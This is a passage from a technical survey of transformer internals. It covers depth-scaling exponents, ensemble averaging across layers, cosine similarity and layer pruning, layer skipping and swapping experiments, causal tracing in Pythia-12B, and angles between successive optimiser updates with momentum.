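| Source of error | Error per layer | Loss if errors are independent | Loss if errors all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
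| Straight steps along a smooth path | 1/ℓ² | 1/ℓ³ | 1/ℓ² |
| Incomplete training on a smooth path | 1/ℓ | 1/ℓ | Does not fall |
| Ensemble averaging | 1/ℓ | 1/ℓ | Does not fall |

The fully trained smooth students had an exponent near 3, so their layers' errors seem to have been largely independent. A teacher with independent weights has no smooth velocity for the student to follow. If the student copied only the local velocity at the start of each stretch, its final error would not shrink with depth. Liu and colleagues conclude that the student must instead approximate the teacher's whole transformation in every layer and average the results.

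They also checked this account by changing the students so that each layer contained two MLPs. The first estimated the state halfway along the step, and the second used this estimate to calculate the increment, which is a standard way to follow a smooth curve more accurately. The exponent rose from about 3 to about 4 with the smooth teacher but stayed near 1 with the independent teacher.

The theory predicts 5 for the new smooth students if their errors are independent and 4 if the errors agree. Liu and colleagues suspect that the larger students had not finished training. Even so, the change helped only where the teacher was smooth, and this is the strongest evidence that the two groups of students work differently. Making a similar change to a small language model would probably be more informative than measuring more angles.

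### The depth exponent of language models

To compare language models with the students, Liu and colleagues needed to separate the effect of depth from everything else that reduces the loss. They assumed that it is a sum of four parts:

loss = c_m/m^(α_m) + c_ℓ/ℓ^(α_ℓ) + c_D/D^(α_D) + L_0

Here m is the width, D is the number of training tokens and L_0 is the loss that no model can avoid. They fitted this formula to data from Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind study that trained many language models of different sizes. They left out the 40 points with the highest losses, most of them from early in training, and used the remaining 203.

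The depth exponent was 1.2 ± 0.3. The first and last layers behave differently from the rest, so Liu and colleagues also tried replacing ℓ with ℓ − 2, which gave 1.1 ± 0.2. Both results are far below 3, the value for fully trained smooth students, and less far below 2, the value smooth dynamics would give if the layers' errors agreed.

The uncertainty is harder to judge than it appears from these figures. When Liu and colleagues repeated the original fit on 200 random resamplings of the same points, the depth exponent averaged 1.01 and varied by only 0.02. Two estimates of the same uncertainty should not differ by a factor of 15, and the smaller one is implausibly precise. The formula predicted the loss of held-out points to within 0.4% on average, but it could still divide that loss wrongly between width and depth, especially since deeper Chinchilla models are usually wider too.

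In a follow-up, *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that the exponents are the same for a wide range of language models and datasets. They set the width and depth exponents to 1 and the data exponent to 1/3, and fit only the coefficients. That fit cannot test the exponents, but they also fit 235 Chinchilla points with the exponents free and find a depth exponent of 0.97 ± 0.20. This agrees with the earlier result, though it comes from almost the same data.

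Other models add little evidence about depth. Liu and Gore fitted three numbers to the final losses of six Pythia models, and call this family's evidence on width and depth less conclusive. The depth coefficient was 7.26, compared with 2.98 for Chinchilla. In the Farseer family, width is proportional to depth, so no fit can separate their effects.

Their formula also suggests why the depth exponent is hard to measure. In a model that makes the best use of its training budget, the data, width and depth terms should be in the ratio 3:2:1. Depth would then account for only a sixth of the loss that a better model could remove, so a small error in either of the other terms could noticeably change the estimated depth exponent.

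### From angles and exponents to ensemble averaging

Liu and colleagues conclude that inverse depth scaling in language models is "likely due to ensemble averaging". The middle layers each turn the hidden state by a similar, small angle, which counts against strict composition. The increments from neighbouring layers are nearly perpendicular and the depth exponent is near 1, which both count against smooth dynamics. Ensemble averaging is the remaining hypothesis of the three. The students with independent teachers show the same pattern.

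The argument depends on wide angles being incompatible with smooth dynamics. The tied-weight students give one reason to doubt this, and recurrent models give another. In *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025) trained a 12-layer model in which some layers run repeatedly on their own output. Successive steps in these loops use the same weights, yet late in training the cosine between consecutive steps settled at about 0.5 to 0.65, or 60 to 49 degrees.

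Pappone and colleagues describe the path as a spiral with nearly constant curvature. They studied only one model, and they inject random noise when a block runs, which may widen the angles. The angles are also well below 90 degrees. Still, the results show that a fairly wide angle between two steps need not mean that the steps perform different or independent computations, because a single fixed rule can produce updates in different directions as the state it acts on changes.

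An exponent near 1 can also have more than one explanation. The students of a smooth teacher had this exponent when the teacher's probabilities were sharply peaked, because training was so slow. Language models also learn peaked distributions, since in many contexts only a few next tokens are likely. Liu and Gore use this fact to explain why the loss of language models falls slowly during training. An incompletely trained smooth network could therefore have the same exponent as an ensemble.

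Liu and colleagues reply that their formula has a separate term for training data, so the depth term should describe what remains after training has converged. This reply depends on the assumption that the terms add. In their own derivation, however, the error from incomplete training depends on both depth and training time, and the formula has no term that combines the two.

Even if the exponent is 1, a process other than averaging could produce it. In *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied small attention models that predict a number for a new input from examples in their context. In their models with linear attention, the early layers learned the strongest patterns in the data and weaker patterns needed more depth, so the layers worked in sequence rather than as an ensemble. The depth exponent ranged from 1.12 to 3.31, depending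 on how quickly the strength of the patterns fell off. The lower end of that range would fit the Chinchilla data well.

The layers' errors must also be independent. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* reports a relevant experiment that skips one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time while the model works on school maths problems, then measures how much the increments of later layers change. Skipping a layer in the first half often changed later increments greatly. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, although layers in both halves mattered about equally for the model's predictions.

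The second half therefore looks more like a set of separate contributors than the first half, where layers build on each other's output. But layers that do not depend on each other's output can still make the same mistakes, because they read nearly the same residual stream and are trained on the same loss. Averaging removes only the errors that differ between layers, and the skipping experiment does not measure errors, so it cannot show whether they differ.

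Peng and colleagues give an exact way to separate the two kinds of error. If a model's prediction is the average of ℓ separate predictions, its mean squared error is

C + (A − C)/ℓ

where A is the average squared error of a single layer's prediction and C is the average product of the errors of two different layers. C represents the error that the layers share, and A − C measures how much they disagree. If A is 1 and C is 0.2, for example, 4 layers have an error of 0.4 and 24 layers have an error of 0.233. No number of layers brings it below 0.2.

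This formula holds for any set of predictions, so, as Peng and colleagues point out, it does not by itself imply inverse depth scaling. The error falls as 1/ℓ only if C and A − C level off as the network gets deeper. A − C would not level off if each layer supplied a different, perpendicular piece of the answer. Multiplying one piece by ℓ, to treat it as a prediction of the whole, would then give a very bad prediction, and A − C would grow in proportion to ℓ. Measuring how A − C changes with depth could therefore distinguish averaging from division of labour. The angle between increments might not, because it would be 90 degrees for division of labour and could be close to 90 degrees for averaging.

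In the main experiment by Peng and colleagues, both quantities stabilized. The model, which used ordinary, nonlinear attention, had to find the two examples most similar to a new input and average their labels. Every layer read the same fixed context, so the final output was an average of separate predictions. The loss fell roughly as 1/ℓ for all the kinds of data they tested.

The layers of this ensemble were not interchangeable. A one-layer model was slightly better than a 256-layer model on the easiest contexts but much worse on the hard ones. Peng and colleagues think different layers' rules for selecting examples fail in different contexts, so the layers together cover more cases. They suggest that layers might even specialise in different types of context, in which case the ensemble would be both averaging and specialising.

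The result was less general in a more realistic model. When the layers also updated the context, the loss still fell roughly as 1/ℓ if the answer depended on two examples, but extra depth did not help if it depended on sixteen. When each layer works on the output of earlier layers, as in a language model, the error can also be divided between layers in more than one way. Peng and colleagues consider their formula less natural in this case and leave a version for language models to future work.

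Three of the four researchers on this paper also worked on the original study, and they write that it did not explain why layers become similar. Liu and colleagues say in the original study that, without a derivation from first principles, they cannot rule out other mechanisms that would produce the same scaling and similar hidden states.

Current evidence makes fully trained smooth dynamics unlikely for most of the middle layers. The case for ensemble averaging is weaker, because it relies partly on ruling out the other two of three possibilities.

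### An illustration: nearly perpendicular layers that act together

Successive layers can act together even when the angle between what they add is close to 90 degrees. The following example uses invented numbers to show why.

Take ℓ increments, each of length a, and suppose that every pair has the same cosine c. To find the squared length of their sum, add up the inner products of all pairs, including each increment with itself. The ℓ increments contribute a² each, and the ℓ(ℓ − 1) ordered pairs of different increments contribute ca² each. The total is

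ℓa²(1 + (ℓ − 1)c)

If c is positive, each increment can consist of a shared part of length a√c, which points the same way in every layer, and an individual part of length a√(1 − c), which is perpendicular to the shared part and to the other individual parts. Over ℓ layers, the shared parts add up to a length of ℓa√c, while the individual parts add up to only a√(ℓ(1 − c)).

With ℓ = 24 and c = 0.05, an angle of 87 degrees, the shared part makes up only 5% of the squared length of each increment, so it barely shows when two neighbours are compared. Yet it contributes 28.8a² of the sum's squared length of 51.6a², or about 56%.

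The angle between neighbours also says nothing about layers that are further apart. Four arrangements of 24 increments show how much this can matter.

| Arrangement | Angle between neighbours | Squared length of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| All increments are perpendicular | 90 degrees | 24a² |
| Every pair has a cosine of 0.05 | 87 degrees | 51.6a² |
| Neighbours have a cosine of 0.05, and it shrinks 20-fold with each further layer of separation | 87 degrees | 26.4a² |
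| Odd layers all push one way, and even layers all push in one perpendicular direction | 90 degrees | 288a² |

In the last arrangement, every neighbouring pair is exactly perpendicular, yet the network consists of two perfectly coordinated groups.

There is some reason to expect the increments in real models to have a shared part. In the Pythia family, the average turn per middle layer falls roughly as 1/depth. If each turn went in a new direction, deeper networks would move the hidden state less far. In that case, 22 turns of 0.45 radians would leave the state 84 degrees from where it started, but 88 turns of a quarter of that size would leave it only 55 degrees away. For a deeper network to move the state as far, its increments must point at least slightly in the same direction. Published angles between neighbouring states and between neighbouring increments do not show whether deeper models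 do move the state as far.

Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024) came closer to measuring all the pairs in *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, which studied more than 30 language models on 1,200 benchmark prompts. They scaled every increment to length 1, added the increments and divided the number of layers by the length of the sum. A straight path would score 1, and a path of ℓ perpendicular increments would score √ℓ. The average score was 4.25 in trained models and 6.54 in untrained ones.

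Because the length of the sum depends on every pair, this score can be converted into an average cosine:

average cosine = (ℓ/score² − 1)/(ℓ − 1)

For a model with 32 layers, perpendicular increments would score 5.66. A score of 4.25 corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.025, or an angle of 88.6 degrees, and a score of 6.54 to an average cosine of about −0.008. If every pair of increments had a cosine of 0.025, the component they share would supply about 45% of the squared length of their sum. These conversions are rough because the published scores are averages over models with 12 to 80 layers. Aubry and colleagues interpret the lower score in trained models as considerable linearity, but it is much closer to the score for perpendicular increments than to the score for a straight line.

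Comparing a layer's increment with the existing residual stream also picks up small amounts of agreement. In the illustration, ignoring the starting vector, the 24th increment would have a cosine of only 0.05 with the 23rd but about 0.17 with the sum of the first 23. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* reports that in Llama 3.1 70B the cosine between increment and residual stream is mostly negative in the first half of the network, apart from the earliest layers, and turns positive around the middle. Layers in the second half thus tend to strengthen what is already there. A layer with a positive cosine may also write new features, and the cosine does not show which earlier layers the increment agrees with.

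An average cosine has a similar weakness, because a few strongly aligned layers can produce the same value as slight agreement among all of them. A 24-layer model has 276 pairs of layers, only 23 of them neighbours. In a table of all 276 cosines, a direction shared by every layer would appear as small positive values throughout. If the layers followed a smooth path, the values would be high for nearby layers and fall with distance. Separate groups of layers would appear as blocks.

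## Whether a small angle means that a layer does little

Most middle layers of a language model turn the hidden state only slightly. Many researchers conclude that such layers are redundant, and some delete them to make the model smaller and faster. Their reasoning has three premises:

1. The layer turns the hidden state by a small angle.
2. Later layers respond to the direction of the hidden state and not to its length.
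3. A small change of direction in one layer causes only a small change in the model's predictions.

It follows that the model would predict almost the same tokens without the layer. The first premise is a measurement. The second is roughly true, although length sometimes matters. *FinerCut* (2024), which describes a pruning method, lists ignoring length as a drawback of angular distance. The argument depends most on the third premise, which an angle cannot test because that premise is about what later layers do with the change.

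Some researchers also conclude that neighbouring layers do the same job. That follows only if layers that turn the hidden state by similar amounts do so for similar reasons.

### Pruning by similarity

*ShortGPT* (2024) scores each layer by its Block Influence, which is 1 minus the average cosine between the hidden states entering and leaving the layer, and removes the layers with the lowest scores. A layer that turned every state by 0.45 radians, the angle for a typical middle layer of Pythia-410M, would score 0.10. As evidence for this ranking, the paper reports that removing a layer with a higher score tends to raise perplexity more.

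*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) applies the same idea to blocks of layers. For a chosen number of layers to remove, n, it measures the angle between the states entering and leaving each possible block of n layers. It then deletes the block with the smallest angle and connects the layers on either side. A short period of further training, called healing, recovers some of the lost performance. Measuring across the whole block matters because small changes in direction from individual layers can add up.

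In *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, Shao, Wang and Fang (2026) use similarity to label layers rather than delete them. They propose that early layers turn text into abstract concepts, middle layers reason with them and late layers turn the result back into text. In the middle layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct, they found that hidden states were more similar for the same question in two languages than for different questions in one language, which supports a division into stages.

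Shao and colleagues then split the reasoning stage in two. They call neighbouring layers idle when the cosine between their states is above 0.95, because they reason that a layer that leaves the state so similar adds little new information. In one of their examples, layers 23 to 28 are idle.

A cosine of 0.95 is an angle of 18 degrees. To turn the state that far, a layer must add a perpendicular increment about a third as long as the state, which is large for a layer that supposedly does little. Six consecutive layers like this would turn the state by 43 degrees if each turned it in a new direction, and by 109 degrees if they all kept turning it in the same plane. Shao and colleagues also took the hidden states only from the last position of the prompt, so a layer that changes the state little there could still change it more at other positions.

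### A layer with a small angle that decides the answer

*Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) disputes the third premise. It proves that for any set of labelled examples and any score above zero, however small, there is a transformer that gets every example right but gets every one wrong when its lowest-scoring layer, which has exactly that score, is removed.

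Their proof begins with a simpler case that has three layers and a hidden state with three entries. The model answers "class 0" if the first entry is larger than the second and "class 1" otherwise, and the right answer is class 0. With small numbers filled in, it works like this:

| Step | Hidden state | Turn |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 1, 0) | |
| Layer 1 adds 10 to the third entry | (0, 1, 10) | 84 degrees |
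| Layer 2 adds 1 to the first entry | (1, 1, 10) | 6 degrees |
| Layer 3 adds ten times the first entry to itself and takes 10 from the third | (11, 1, 0) | 84 degrees |

Without layer 2, the first entry stays at zero, so layer 3 has nothing to multiply and the final state is (0, 1, 0), which gives the wrong answer. If we replace 10 with 1,000 throughout, layer 2 turns the state by only 0.06 degrees, but the answer still depends on that layer.

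For the example to work, a later layer must amplify the small change (Hinostroza and colleagues call this a snowball effect), and the other layers must make large changes that do not affect the answer. The proof shows that such a network can exist, but experiments are needed to find out whether training produces anything similar.

To test whether a small angle means that a layer does little, they removed single layers from Mistral, Pythia and OLMo models and measured the loss of accuracy on ten datasets. They left out the first two and last two layers, which are obviously important. Removing layers with higher cosine scores tended to cause larger losses, but the correlation was moderate in Pythia (0.46), weak in Mistral (0.23) and very weak in OLMo (0.15). The clearest exception was layer 16 of OLMo, which has a very low score. Removing it cut accuracy by 66% on average, and to chance level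 on a set of hard science questions.

Hinostroza and colleagues also report that cosine gave layers the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. This is weaker evidence against cosine than it seems, because with 28 layers a random ranking would be wrong 96.4% of the time, and even a good measure would seldom get the exact rank right. When they ignored small errors, cosine was wrong in 53.6% of cases.

A layer's importance depends on the task. Removing layer 14 of OLMo reduced accuracy by about 41% on a set of maths problems but only about 1% on a set of coding problems. Removing layer 23 of Mistral improved accuracy on the maths problems by about 25%. Cosine scores hardly changed between datasets, so they could not have predicted these differences.

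Cosine is still useful for choosing which layers to remove. When Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers in Llama-3-8B, the average score on eight benchmarks fell from 70.0 to 59.5 if they chose the layers by cosine, and to 67.5 if they chose them by accuracy on each task's training set. But choosing by perplexity, which also tests the model's output, gave 54.9. Cosine took about nine minutes on average, and the accuracy test took nearly five hours. The accuracy test did worse than cosine when they used general web text to choose one set of layers for all eight benchmarks. Gahtan and colleagues likewise found that Block Influence was better at choosing layers to remove than their own measure of effective depth.

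Successful pruning is even weaker evidence about what the removed layers did if the model is trained further afterwards, which is called healing. A model that recovers this way doesn't show that the removed layers were redundant, because the remaining layers may have learned to do their work. Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from models and then healed them. The models performed about equally well whichever method was used to choose the layers, and even a random choice was competitive. The methods differed clearly only when half the layers were removed.

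### A small part of the update that points elsewhere

The counterexample puts the important change in a layer of its own, but a layer can also make a large, unimportant change and a small, important one at the same time. In *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, Yoo (2026) splits what each layer does into two parts:

h_(l+1) = T(h_l) + r

The map T predicts each token's next hidden state from that token's current state alone. To fit it, Yoo finds other hidden states close to the current one and looks for a simple transformation that approximates what the layer does to them. The remainder r is the part of the next hidden state that T does not predict. It may include information from other tokens, although Yoo does not assume that all of it comes from attention.

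The change that T predicts, T(h_l) − h_l, was almost parallel to the layer's whole increment. The remainder pointed in a different direction, often more than 60 degrees from the predicted change. Yoo then replaced the layer's output with T(h_l), ran the rest of the model and used KL divergence to measure how much its predictions changed. KL divergence is zero when two sets of predictions agree and grows as they differ. The table gives the rank correlation between the error of T and this change in the predictions. A value of 1 would mean that a larger error always went with a larger change.

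| Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.906 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.883 |
| Mamba-370m | 0.865 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.837 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.804 |
| Mamba-130m | 0.605 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.321 |

The pattern also appears in the Mamba models, which have no attention, so it is not specific to models with attention. DistilGPT-2 is the main exception. Its small size cannot fully explain this, because Pythia-70m is smaller and has the highest correlation.

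A part of a layer's increment can matter even if it hardly affects the angle. Suppose the increment is half as long as the hidden state and perpendicular to it, so it turns the state by 26.6 degrees. If the remainder is a tenth as long as the increment and perpendicular to the rest of it, removing the remainder would change the angle by only about 0.1 degrees.

The effect on the prediction depends on the gradient g of the correct token's score, which measures how fast the score rises as the hidden state moves in each direction. A small change v in the state changes the score by about g · v. If g is parallel to the remainder, the remainder produces the entire change in the score, even though it makes up only 1% of the increment's squared length. Cosine similarity weights all directions equally, even though later layers are much more sensitive to some than to others.

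Yoo concludes that functionally important computation is concentrated in the remainder. The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because in almost any network a worse approximation of a hidden state will change the output more, whatever the missing part contains. A better test would compare the effect of omitting the remainder with the effect of an equally long error in a random direction.

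The correlation was also weakest where the approximation was worst. Yoo grouped cases by small, medium and large errors. With simple linear maps, the rank correlation was 0.80 for the small errors but only 0.06 for the large ones, which averaged 62% of the length of the state. Errors that large are hard to reconcile with a tokenwise part that is nearly parallel to the whole increment, so the two are probably not nearly parallel in every layer.

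### Skipping, swapping and repeating layers

Interventions test the third premise without relying on angles. In an early test, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) deleted one layer at a time and found that only the first was crucial, since deleting any other hardly raised perplexity.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, then tested the altered models on a million tokens of text similar to their training data. The altered models kept 72–95% of the original prediction accuracy without further training. But deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers in Pythia. Among the middle layers, swapping two did less harm than deleting one.

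Small angles help explain why swapping layers does so little harm. If layer 10 turns the state only slightly, layer 11 reads nearly the same input whether it runs before or after layer 10. Its output should also be similar, unless the layer is especially sensitive to that small difference. The two layers could do completely different jobs and still be swapped with little harm, so swapping shows that layers are fairly independent, not that they are alike.

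*Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether middle layers are alike by rearranging the layers of Llama 2 and BERT-Large without further training. The hidden states of the middle layers had high cosine similarity, even between layers far apart. Skipping a few middle layers did limited damage, and so did running the middle layers in reverse or random order. But replacing the middle layers with copies of the central one did by far the most damage, and quickly reduced Llama 2 to the level of guessing.

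Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers perform different functions. This is plausible, but nearly perpendicular increments would be enough to explain the result. Suppose 20 layers each add an increment of length 1, all at right angles to one another. Skipping all 20 leaves the state 4.5 away from where it should be. Replacing them with 20 copies of one layer leaves it 19.5 away, if every copy adds the same increment. The same would happen if the layers were very noisy estimates of one transformation, as in ensemble averaging, because repeating one layer adds the same error 20 times.

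Sun and colleagues also gave a group of middle layers the same input and averaged their outputs. Performance declined gradually on most tasks but steeply on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Passing the average through the same layers several times helped, and the best number of passes grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers in the group. Sun and colleagues suggest that some layers contribute only once others have prepared the input. Repeated passes may also help because averaging the outputs of 20 layers divides the sum of their increments by 20, and further passes restore some of the lost change to the hidden state.

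A cleaner test is to replace one layer at a time with another. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) did this in several models and measured the KL divergence from the original predictions. In Llama-3.1-8B, 27 of the 31 neighbouring pairs scored below 0.05, which Garcia classes as strongly similar. In Qwen3-8B, no pair scored below 0.10. A layer can therefore often replace its neighbour in Llama-3.1-8B, but not in Qwen3-8B, which is of similar size.

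Even a low score is ambiguous, because the original layer may have done little. In GPT-2 Medium, the best pair of layers scored 0.036, and deleting one of them raised the loss by about 0.05. These figures measure different things on different texts, but they suggest that a similar layer may be only slightly better than no layer.

Swapping two adjacent layers changed the predictions less than replacing one with a copy of the other. In Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, this gap grew during training, which is consistent with the layers becoming more specialised while remaining fairly independent of each other's output.

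Garcia then removed layers using several criteria. The table shows how much removing three layers raised perplexity. SLEB is a method that repeatedly tests which layer can be removed with the least harm to the model.

| How Garcia chose the three layers | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest turn (Block Influence) | +489.5% | +20.3% |
| At random | +40.4% | +17.2% |
| Least change when swapped | +40.3% | +10.2% |
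| Least change when replaced | +39.1% | +48.1% |
| Direct tests of removal (SLEB) | +28.3% | +11.2% |

Block Influence did no better than a random choice of layers in either model, though there was only one random choice for each. The way Garcia calculated the scores may have contributed to the collapse in Llama. Those scores selected layers 2, 3 and 5, but *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that studies of Llama and other language models often find more redundancy in the middle-to-late layers. In Pythia-1.4B, Block Influence did better than any other criterion when Garcia removed five layers. Its performance evidently varies a great deal between models and set-ups.

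A layer's importance can also depend on which prediction the experiment measures. In Llama 3.1 70B, *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* found that layers in the second half, apart from the last few, add much less relative to the length of the stream than layers in the first half. Skipping one of them at earlier tokens hardly affects the predictions for later tokens, so these layers matter mainly for the current token. Curth and colleagues found that updates in later layers also become more closely aligned with the stream, so the stream turns even less. A small angle late in the network may therefore come from a layer that adjusts the prediction for the next token but has little effect on later ones.

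### Where middle layers cannot be spared

The tolerance found in these experiments depends heavily on the task. In recent studies, performance consistently drops much more on arithmetic and long reasoning than on multiple-choice questions or ordinary text.

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers from several models, choosing them by Block Influence in one set of experiments. They then trained each pruned model on answers the original model had written. The pruned Llama-3.1-8B kept about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice benchmarks but only 63.4% on tasks where it had to write out an answer.

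On GSM8K, pruning reduced Llama's accuracy from 79.3% to 0.9% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 89.4% to 2.1%. Training every remaining weight on similar maths problems raised their accuracy to only 51.5% and 65.2%. Mistral-7B, which solved 46.1% of the problems before pruning, reached only 11.3% after retraining. The losses that remained after retraining are stronger evidence that the removed layers did something useful than the losses immediately after pruning, because part of the immediate loss could come from giving the remaining layers unfamiliar inputs.

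Removing even one layer could sharply reduce performance in maths or coding, while the quality of news summaries remained largely stable. To find out why, Shrestha and colleagues gave the models simple sums, such as (7 + 5) − 6, and checked only the first token of the answer. Removing layers near the middle of Llama also reduced accuracy on these sums, so the damage was not limited to long chains of reasoning. Removing layer 23 of Qwen caused many more errors in matching parentheses in code.

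Other studies found similar differences between tasks. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing certain layers cut accuracy on maths by up to 80%, while no layer was critical for recalling facts. The same layers remained critical after several kinds of later training. In Llama-3.1-8B, *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that maths questions were sensitive to the removal of layers across more of the network than common-sense questions were, although removing early layers caused moderate losses of up to 6 percentage points. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) removed one or two layers from reasoning models and found that they often got stuck rechecking the same wrong possibilities.

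A small angle is still some guide to which layers do little. Nepal and colleagues observed that the layers critical for maths were also those where the hidden states changed most. But none of these studies supports treating a small average angle over ordinary text as proof that the model can do without that layer on every task.

Removing layers one at a time can also miss work that depends on two layers together. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, isolate this joint contribution by comparing versions of the model with different layers switched off. For two layers, the calculation is

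joint contribution = f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither)

where f is the result with the named layers running. If each layer simply adds its own independent part, the joint contribution is zero. Kim and Lim measured it in saved versions of Pythia, OLMo and Amber models. Deleting the joint contributions raised perplexity more than deleting equally long vectors in random directions, in all 35 comparisons. This is the kind of control that Yoo's correlations lack.

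In seven models, pairs of layers with more similar hidden states tended to have smaller joint contributions. Similarity is therefore some evidence of how much layers depend on each other, but it is not a reliable substitute for measuring that dependence. Choosing blocks to remove by similarity or by joint contribution often led to the same choices in Pythia, but the choices differed in Amber.

### Two groups of layers in Pythia-12B

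Layers can turn the hidden state by similar amounts and still specialise. Liu and colleagues looked for specialisation with causal tracing, which damages a model's input and then repairs one hidden state at a time to see which repairs bring back the right answer.

They gave Pythia-12B, which they list as having 36 layers, the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown". The correct next word is "Seattle". First they ran the prompt normally and saved every hidden state. Then they added random noise to the starting vectors of the words that name the building, so that the model no longer gave the right answer. Finally, they repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring the saved hidden state at one layer and one token, and recorded the probability of "Seattle".

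Restoring the hidden state at any of the three tokens for "Space Needle" substantially raised the probability in an earlier group of layers, and restoring it at "downtown" did so in a later group. Liu and colleagues infer that the earlier group retrieves the model's stored information about the building, and the later group uses the word "downtown" to extract the city.

Within each group, the probability fluctuated from layer to layer without a clear trend. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that many layers store or apply similar information in a noisy way. They propose that ensemble averaging happens within each group and that different groups do different jobs.

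The experiment supports the division into groups better than it supports averaging. Restoring a hidden state after layer 12, for example, restores everything layers 1 to 12 have written to it, because the residual stream carries earlier additions forward. So even if a single layer wrote the key information, restoring the state after any of the next several layers could still help. Liu and colleagues reply that the probability should then stay the same from layer to layer instead of fluctuating. But later restorations leave fewer layers to use the restored state, so some variation is likely even without redundant storage.

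The evidence also comes from only one prompt and one draw of the noise. Liu and colleagues tried six Pythia models, but the five smaller ones gave "Seattle" almost no probability even without damage, so there was nothing to trace. They compared the result with published traces from GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B, and judged that each group covers a roughly constant share of the network's depth.

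Other work makes it more credible that layers form groups. Sun and colleagues found separate groups of beginning, middle and ending layers in Llama 2, and the first two groups grew in proportion to the model's depth. Lad and colleagues suggest four overlapping stages. Early layers combine pieces of words into units, the next layers build up features, later ones turn the features into predictions, and the last ones remove noise. Lad and colleagues expect layers to act as an ensemble mainly in the third stage, whereas Liu and colleagues allow for averaging in every group.

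The angles between successive hidden states would not reveal these groups. If 11 layers retrieved facts and the next 11 extracted answers, all 22 could each turn the state by 0.45 radians, because the angle measures how far a layer turns the state, not the direction. The depth exponent would not reveal the groups either. If a deeper model had the same two groups with twice as many layers in each, and the errors within each group were independent, the part of the loss caused by those errors would still halve.

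## The angle between successive updates of the same weights

Angles between hidden states describe a network at one moment, with its weights fixed. To find out whether training keeps moving the same weights in the same direction, researchers compare each update with the next:

cos(ΔW_t, ΔW_(t+1)) = ⟨ΔW_t, ΔW_(t+1)⟩ / (‖ΔW_t‖ ‖ΔW_(t+1)‖)

The angle brackets stand for the inner product. If the optimiser only subtracts η P_t from the weights, the learning rate cancels, and the cosine between successive updates equals the cosine between P_t and P_(t+1). For a whole network, Chen and colleagues sum the inner products over all the weight matrices and divide by the product of the two updates' overall lengths.

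Two successive steps of equal length a move the weights a net distance of a√(2 + 2c), where c is the cosine of the angle between the steps. This distance is 2a if the steps point the same way, 1.41a if they are perpendicular, and zero if the second reverses the first. At a cosine of −0.03 it is 1.39a, almost as far as perpendicular steps would move the weights.

### Other angles in weight space

The angle between W_t and W_(t+1) measures how far one step turns the weights themselves. *Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training* (Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi, 2024) uses this angle to study warmup, the common practice of starting training with small steps. Without warmup, the first steps turned the weights of a small GPT-2 model through unusually large angles. Changing the optimiser to control the angle reduced the benefit of warmup but did not remove it.

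The angle by which an update turns the weights depends mostly on its length relative to theirs. If the weights have a length of 100, a perpendicular update of length 0.1 turns them by 0.06 degrees. A second update of the same length turns them by about the same amount whether it continues in the same direction or reverses the first.

The angle between two checkpoint displacements depends on how the updates within each one combine. Other studies compare the column spaces of weight changes. The column space of a weight change is the set of all vectors it can produce as outputs, so the angle between two column spaces shows whether the changes affect the same output directions. This angle doesn't depend on the sign of either change, because a change and its exact reversal have the same column space.

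| Angle between | If the second change repeats the first | If the second change reverses the first |
|---|---|---|
| Two successive updates | 0 degrees | 180 degrees |
| The weights before and after one update | Small | Small |
| Two checkpoint displacements | 0 degrees | 180 degrees |
| The column spaces of two weight changes | 0 degrees | 0 degrees |

### Momentum makes unrelated gradients look aligned

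With momentum, the optimiser steps along a running average of the gradients:

M_t = βM_(t−1) + (1 − β)G_t

Here G_t is the newest gradient and β is usually 0.9 or more. If the gradients are independent random vectors that average zero, training has nothing to learn from them. With β = 0.9, each new average is still 0.9 times the old one plus a small vector nearly perpendicular to it. Once the length of the average has settled, the cosine between successive updates is 0.9, an angle of 26 degrees, because both updates contain mostly the same old gradients.

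Many optimisers process the average further, which changes this baseline. Lion, for example, keeps only the sign of each entry, which lowers a cosine of 0.9 to 0.71 if the entries follow a bell curve.

Momentum can also keep the cosine between successive updates high when successive gradients oppose each other. If successive gradients had a cosine of −0.03 and gradients further apart were unrelated, the cosine between updates would fall only from 0.9 to 0.894. Kosson and colleagues found stronger opposition in GPT-2 training, where the new gradient and the momentum pointed in opposing directions for most of the run and the momentum cancelled roughly half of the gradient on average.

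### A slow drift hidden by noise

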